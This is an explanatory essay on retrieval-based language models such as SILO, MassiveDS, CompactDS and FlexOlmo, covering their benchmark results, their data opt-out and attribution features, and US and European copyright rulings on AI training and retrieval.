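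The team describe the removal as guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the deleted copy. Material from a popular novel also appears in reviews, fan sites, news stories and unauthorised copies, and the operator has to find each of these before deleting it. The researchers knew which seven files to look for, but to meet an owner's request, the operator would also have to search for partial and altered copies.

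The parameters may also contain copyrighted text that the licences don't cover. Court opinions quote letters, lyrics and contracts, and programmers sometimes paste in code that they had no right to relicense. Min and colleagues warn that their corpus is not safe for every use. Some of its old books are still in copyright outside the United States, and the team did not filter out personal information. SILO's parameters could therefore contain information about a person named in a court judgment, and deleting the judgment from the datastore would not remove it. The team mention the possibility of training separate groups of parameters on low-risk and high-risk text, and Min later worked on models whose owners can remove such a group.

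### The legal argument

US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. They tend to favour "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose. Min and colleagues cite the argument that a text generator has a weaker claim to fair use than, say, a classifier, because it may reproduce its training text word for word. They argue that attribution and opt-out make a fair-use defence more likely to succeed.

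The SILO paper's second example is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves. Erasing one person's data from a parametric model could mean retraining it, but an operator can edit a datastore immediately. This is a good argument about erasure, but it doesn't settle whether the operator may hold the data at all, since the GDPR also requires a legal basis for storing personal data.

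In her 2025 lecture, Min applied the two features, opt-out and attribution, to four complaints. An author who wants her books excluded can opt out, and a writer who wants credit can get attribution. Min suggested that both features support the defence of a developer sued by the *New York Times* for infringement. A developer sued for stripping out authors' names and copyright notices could use attribution to supply them. The answers to the two writers follow fairly directly from the design, but the answer to the infringement suit is more speculative, because the statute's four fair-use factors include neither credit nor opt-out.

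Min and colleagues write that SILO does not completely eliminate legal risk, remove the need for permission where credit is not enough, or stop a model from copying text out of its datastore. Huang and colleagues had already shown such leaks with emails. Min and colleagues also warn that relying on old books could make a model's output more racist or otherwise toxic.

### Reports and rulings since 2023

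The US Copyright Office addressed both training and retrieval in a report released in May 2025. On retrieval, the Office wrote that "RAG also involves the reproduction of copyrighted works", as quoted by the Copyright Clearance Center. An operator who fills a datastore with copyrighted text therefore needs a licence or a defence, just as one who trains on it does. The Office was more sympathetic to training. It expected various training uses to be transformative, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, though whether they were fair would depend on the works, their source and the purpose. It thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative when a system summarises the works it finds, such as news articles, than when it returns links.

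The report does not bind courts, but one part of it supports SILO's approach. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Office concluded that a model's weights may themselves infringe if the model produces close copies of its training text. Parameters trained on low-risk text should rarely have this problem.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. He allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and keep the scans. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer,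 but only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful.

*Bartz* is awkward for SILO because Alsup approved of training on copyrighted text, which SILO avoids, and more closely scrutinized the stored copies that SILO depends on. How the operator obtained those copies would matter a great deal, and SILO's own book datastore came from Books3, a collection taken from a pirate site.

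The first US appeals court to rule on training, however, rejected a fair use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop a rival search tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomes the decision on behalf of copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as damaging to fair use. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading may be too broad, because Ross was building a direct competitor and the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

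Ross had also divided its text in the opposite way to SILO. It used the copyrighted summaries for training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes its product as answering lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain in the US. The ruling therefore supports Min's premise that training on copyrighted text is risky, but it does not show that storing and retrieving the same text would have been safer.

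In an early ruling on a retrieval product, a federal judge in New York refused in November 2025 to dismiss news publishers' claims that summaries produced by the AI company Cohere infringed their articles. The publishers alleged that Cohere's system retrieved the articles and gave readers a substitute for them. The judge did not decide whether the summaries infringed.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model's parameters contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. The same month the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because its weights did not store them. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a developer could infringe just by holding a model that has memorised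 protected text, and SILO's method of keeping copyrighted text out of the parameters would become more valuable.

There are good arguments for and against treating a datastore more leniently than training. A US appeals court held in 2015 that Google could scan whole books for a search index that showed readers only short extracts. An operator that showed similarly short extracts, linked to the source and honoured opt-outs could argue that it was doing much the same. On the other hand, a datastore holds complete works so that a model can use their wording in its answers, and those answers may replace a visit to the original. The rulings and the Copyright Office's report give this second argument somewhat more support, at least for products that summarise news. SILO has a stronger legal advantage after a defeat in court, because an operator ordered to stop using a book can delete it from the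 datastore, while the developer of a parametric model may have to retrain the model.

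## What changed as models grew, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 researchers could not predict how much a larger datastore would help, because existing systems differed in too many other ways. Shao, He and colleagues, including Asai and Min, varied the datastore's size and kept everything else the same in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024). Their datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens, 83% from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific papers, code, encyclopedias and books. They used retrieval-in-context, placing the best three passages of up to 256 words before each question.

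Testing datastores of many sizes would normally require building an index for each. Shao's team built one index, searched it once for each question and kept the best 1,000 passages. To simulate a datastore a tenth of the size, they kept each of those passages with a probability of one in ten and used the best three that remained. This works because a passage's score depends only on the passage and the question, so removing other passages doesn't change it.

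Perplexity fell steadily as the datastore grew, with no sign of levelling off. The effect on question answering varied across tests, which included TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams.

| Test | Llama-2 7B alone | With 2018 Wikipedia | With all of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
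| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Wikipedia alone, a tiny part of the datastore, supplied all the gain on Natural Questions and about two-thirds of the gain on the other three tests. The rest of the text helped, but much less per token. Its main advantage is that nobody has to choose the right collection in advance. For MedQA, the top passage came from one collection of scientific papers 51.5% of the time, although that collection makes up only 4.8% of the datastore. SILO had used a separate datastore for each kind of text. This result suggests that a single large one can work, at least with retrieval-in-context.

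With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, Llama-2 7B beat Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when neither of those models had a datastore. On MMLU and MedQA, adding a datastore never made a smaller model outperform a larger one.

### Comparing the costs

Shao's team also compared models that had used the same amount of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, because the token passes forwards through the network and then an error signal passes backwards to adjust the weights. Adding a token to the datastore takes only a forward pass through the retriever, at two operations per parameter:

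training cost ≈ 6 × (model parameters) × (training tokens)

datastore cost ≈ 2 × (retriever parameters) × (datastore tokens)

Because the retriever has only 177 million parameters, encoding all of MassiveDS takes an estimated 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes an estimated 8.4 × 10²², about 170 times as many. On the factual questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Pythia-1B with a 100-billion-token datastore matched Pythia-12B. Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the small model and its datastore together took about a twelfth as much computation to build as the large model.

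The model still has to be good enough to use the retrieved text. On MMLU and MedQA, the Pythia models scored near chance with or without a datastore. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute that had been trained on more and better text, improved on both with a datastore.

The formulas leave out the cost of answering questions. A developer pays for training only once, but every query requires a search and adds as many as 768 words for the model to read, though a smaller model costs less to run. Shao and colleagues left this calculation to later work, so their result supports a claim about training budgets but not about the total cost of a product.

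### Retrieval and reasoning

The weaker results on MMLU raised the question of whether a datastore helps with anything beyond recall. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, examined this for kNN-LM, the design behind SILO's best results. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a datastore of either Wikipedia, news and reviews (610 million tokens) or mathematics textbooks (200 million tokens). Perplexity improved whenever the datastore matched the test text. Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia, for example, fell from 10.63 to 9.74. Performance also improved slightly on simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive.

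Scores on tasks that require reasoning mostly fell with kNN-LM. On its own, Llama-2 solved 14.8% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, compared with 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general datastore. Its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 23.2% to 22.5%, even though the datastore contained Wikipedia text. Most of the other losses were under a percentage point, so the evidence that kNN-LM fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

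Better search would not fully solve the problem. When Geng's team ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours, Llama-3's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 23.6% to 46.4%, which still left more than half of the answers wrong. In one of their examples without this guarantee, the model was asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. It correctly answered Tesco on its own, but answered Asda with the datastore. kNN-LM had found a news story about shop opening hours in which the words "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", but the passage did not include which chain was largest.

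This weakens the evidence for SILO, which was mainly based on perplexity. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM does not make up for poor training data. But their datastores were small, and they chose the search settings that gave the best perplexity, while the SILO team tuned them for each classification task.

In July 2025 Min and four colleagues challenged the wider belief that retrieval doesn't help with reasoning. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), they argued that earlier studies had searched the wrong text. Many had used only Wikipedia. MassiveDS was too large for most laboratories, because searching it quickly takes over 12 terabytes of memory. Their datastore, CompactDS, has 380 billion words. To build it, they filtered web pages for quality, which cut them from 894 billion words to 172 billion,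 and added textbooks, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources.

CompactDS finds passages in two stages. A fast search over compressed vectors, which fit in 456 gigabytes of memory, picks up to 1,000 candidates. CompactDS then uses a larger network's uncompressed vectors, stored on disk, to choose the 3 or 10 candidates that the language model reads. The whole search takes less than a second.

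The team tested it on MMLU and four harder benchmarks. MMLU Pro has ten choices per question, AGI Eval uses admissions tests, MATH uses competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web.

| Test | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B with CompactDS | Llama 70B alone | Llama 70B with CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
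| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Average of the five benchmarks | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

The small model gains a substantial 6.8 points on average, where Wikipedia alone would have given it only about one. With the larger model, the average gain shrinks to 2.4 points and all three GPQA scores fall, so the abstract's claim of consistent gains on every benchmark and at every size is too strong. Size doesn't fully explain the weaker results, since QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 on a subset of GPQA. The results don't show how much today's leading models, which are far stronger than any of these, would gain.

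Lyu and colleagues also replaced their datastore with Google Search. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 51.3 with Google and 55.1 with CompactDS, while QwQ did about equally well with either. The team filtered the Google results more strictly to remove copies of the test questions, which put Google at a disadvantage. But on MMLU Pro, Google reached only 46.4 even without that filter.

CompactDS answers the general doubt about retrieval and reasoning, but not Geng's objection to kNN-LM. It uses retrieval-in-context, so the model can read a worked example or a theorem and reason from it, which kNN-LM doesn't allow. The difference matters for SILO, which had gained much less from retrieval-in-context than from kNN-LM. Llama and QwQ had also trained on broad web text, so their results provide little evidence about a model trained only on low-risk text.

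### From replacing training to adding to it

In March 2024 the other three presenters of the 2023 tutorial and four co-authors published a position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They called for retrieval-based models to "supersede" parametric ones, repeating much of the tutorial's case, and then asked why so few people had adopted these models outside question answering. Min was not an author, although the paper cites her work on SILO, NPM and FActScore.

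The paper gave some of the same reasons as the tutorial: searches missed useful text that did not resemble the query, and models made poor use of the passages they were given. It added that engineers had worked much more on speeding up ordinary models than on speeding up systems with large datastores. Asai and colleagues wanted developers to design and train the retriever and the language model to work together, instead of adding search to existing models.

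A year later, in her lecture at New York University, Min said the field had mostly done the opposite. Leading models already used retrieval as a key feature, but the most widely used method was still retrieval-in-context, which she called a two-stage pipeline. Training designs such as RETRO at scale was still an open problem. Newer systems added steps to the pipeline, letting the model decide when to search, write its own queries, discard irrelevant passages and rewrite the rest, but they did not change the network.

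Min presented retrieval as "an alternative way to use the data", in addition to training on it. On one slide, Min expressed a model's capability as the product of its parameter count, the size of its training data and the size of its datastore, and noted that storage is much cheaper than the processors used for training. This formula is a slogan rather than a fitted law, and the MassiveDS results support it for factual questions but much less for exams.

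She also described a way to prepare a model for retrieval without changing its design. Developers usually train on sequences of unrelated documents. Her team placed related documents one after another, using each only once, so that the model could learn to use one document when predicting the next. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 300 billion tokens did 10.5% better on average when given retrieved passages. Min also raised the possibility of a model whose input could hold the whole datastore. Such a model might itself use a nearest-neighbour search to find the relevant part of its input, so she asked whether this would remove retrieval or turn everything into retrieval.

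The revised argument is easier to defend than the call to replace parametric models, but it omits part of the original case. Search in commercial products supports the claims about recent events and rare facts, but it does little to help data owners opt out when the model has also trained on the text it searches.

### FlexOlmo

Min's next approach to opt-out put the removable data back into the model's parameters. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), with Min as last author, presents a model built from parts that different data owners can train separately and later withdraw. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses which of several sub-networks (the experts) process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the text, but with FlexOlmo, data owners never have to share their text.

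The process starts with a public model, which in the experiments had 7 billion parameters and had trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner copies the model's feedforward layers, the parts that process each token separately. The original layers serve as the public expert and stay frozen, as does the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. The owner trains only the new copy and its entry in the router, using 50 billion tokens of their own text. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, experts trained in different places can work together later. In a test with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

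The router holds one vector r for each expert and scores the expert by the dot product of r with x, the vector for the current token. An owner starts with the average of vectors computed from a sample of their documents, then adjusts it during training. To assemble the model, someone stacks the owners' vectors into one table and places their experts side by side. At each layer the output is

y = Σ (highest-scoring experts) softmax(r_i · x) M_i(x)

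where M_i(x) is the output of expert i and the softmax turns the scores into weights. The full model has eight experts, including the public one, and uses four for each token. To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes the expert and its row in the table. The other experts never trained on that text, so its influence goes too. An optional step complicates this guarantee slightly. It tunes the whole router on public text chosen to resemble the private text, and deleting one row would not undo the effect on the others.

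Shi's team used seven stand-ins for private collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, and tested the model on 31 tasks. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but in their results table the average rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%. The same calculation reproduces their reported gain of 10.1% over the best earlier method of merging models, which averaged 47.6. About half of the improvement over the public model comes from mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and coding (1.1 to 17.2), where the public model was very weak.

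In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, averaged 47.8. This was lower than the 51.5 averaged by an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data, although that model used twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

The team tested opt-out by removing the news expert. Performance fell on news writing and changed little on unrelated tasks. News was a mild test, because the public model alone scored 76.0 on it and the full model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would probably lower performance far more.

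Sharing an expert might still reveal some of the text it was trained on. To measure this, Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not seen the documents, 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on them and 0.7% for FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo's rate is low but still amounts to about 70 documents. They recommend that owners of sensitive text use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one example.

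FlexOlmo and a datastore suit different owners:

| | Datastore | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit of removal | A single passage | A whole expert |
| Attribution | Can name the stored passages used | Can show which experts processed a token |
| Updating | Add or replace text | Train an expert again or add one |
| Sharing the text | The operator usually holds a copy | The text stays with its owner |

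A hospital or publisher that cannot release its archive may prefer FlexOlmo. It offers much less to a novelist whose books are among thousands in someone else's collection, because taking them out means retraining the expert trained on that collection or removing the whole expert. FlexOlmo also requires training on the protected text, which SILO was designed to avoid.

### Tracing outputs and moving facts out of the parameters

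People can also audit some parametric models without a datastore. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute released in 2025, takes text written by one of its OLMo models and finds word-for-word matches in the training data. It searches after the model has answered, so it doesn't affect the output. It can show a reader where a suspicious sentence appears in the training data if the developer has kept that data and made it searchable. But a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the tool may miss the source that mattered most if the model paraphrased it.

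Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University, a group that did not include Min, returned to the older aim of keeping facts out of the parameters. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), they changed the training so that a model learns to look facts up instead of memorising them. They used a language model to mark facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and built a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. Before the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, they inserted a request for Napoleon's birth date and the value the database returns.

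The new model trains on this annotated text, but the loss skips the returned values:

L = −Σ m_t log P(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here m_t is 0 for a returned value and 1 for nearly everything else. Training therefore teaches the model to make the right request, but not to predict the returned date. When the model later writes its own request, the database supplies the value and the model continues from there.

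The models' perplexity averaged 1.98 points lower than that of same-size models trained normally on the same text, and their scores on five language-understanding tests were about the same. The largest version, with 382 million parameters, matched the factual precision of Llama-2 7B. Its database, built from Wikipedia, probably helped, at least on FActScore, which also relies on Wikipedia. When the team deleted the relevant entries for a test of forgetting that uses fictional authors, the model lost the targeted facts but kept its general abilities.

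In ordinary retrieval, a model can fall back on its memory when the datastore has no answer. This approach addresses that weakness by making a missing entry produce a failed lookup that software can detect. But the separation is only partial, because it covers facts that fit the database's simple format, and the model can still memorise any that the annotation missed. The approach would not remove an author's style or a long argument from the parameters, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only on models with fewer than 400 million parameters.
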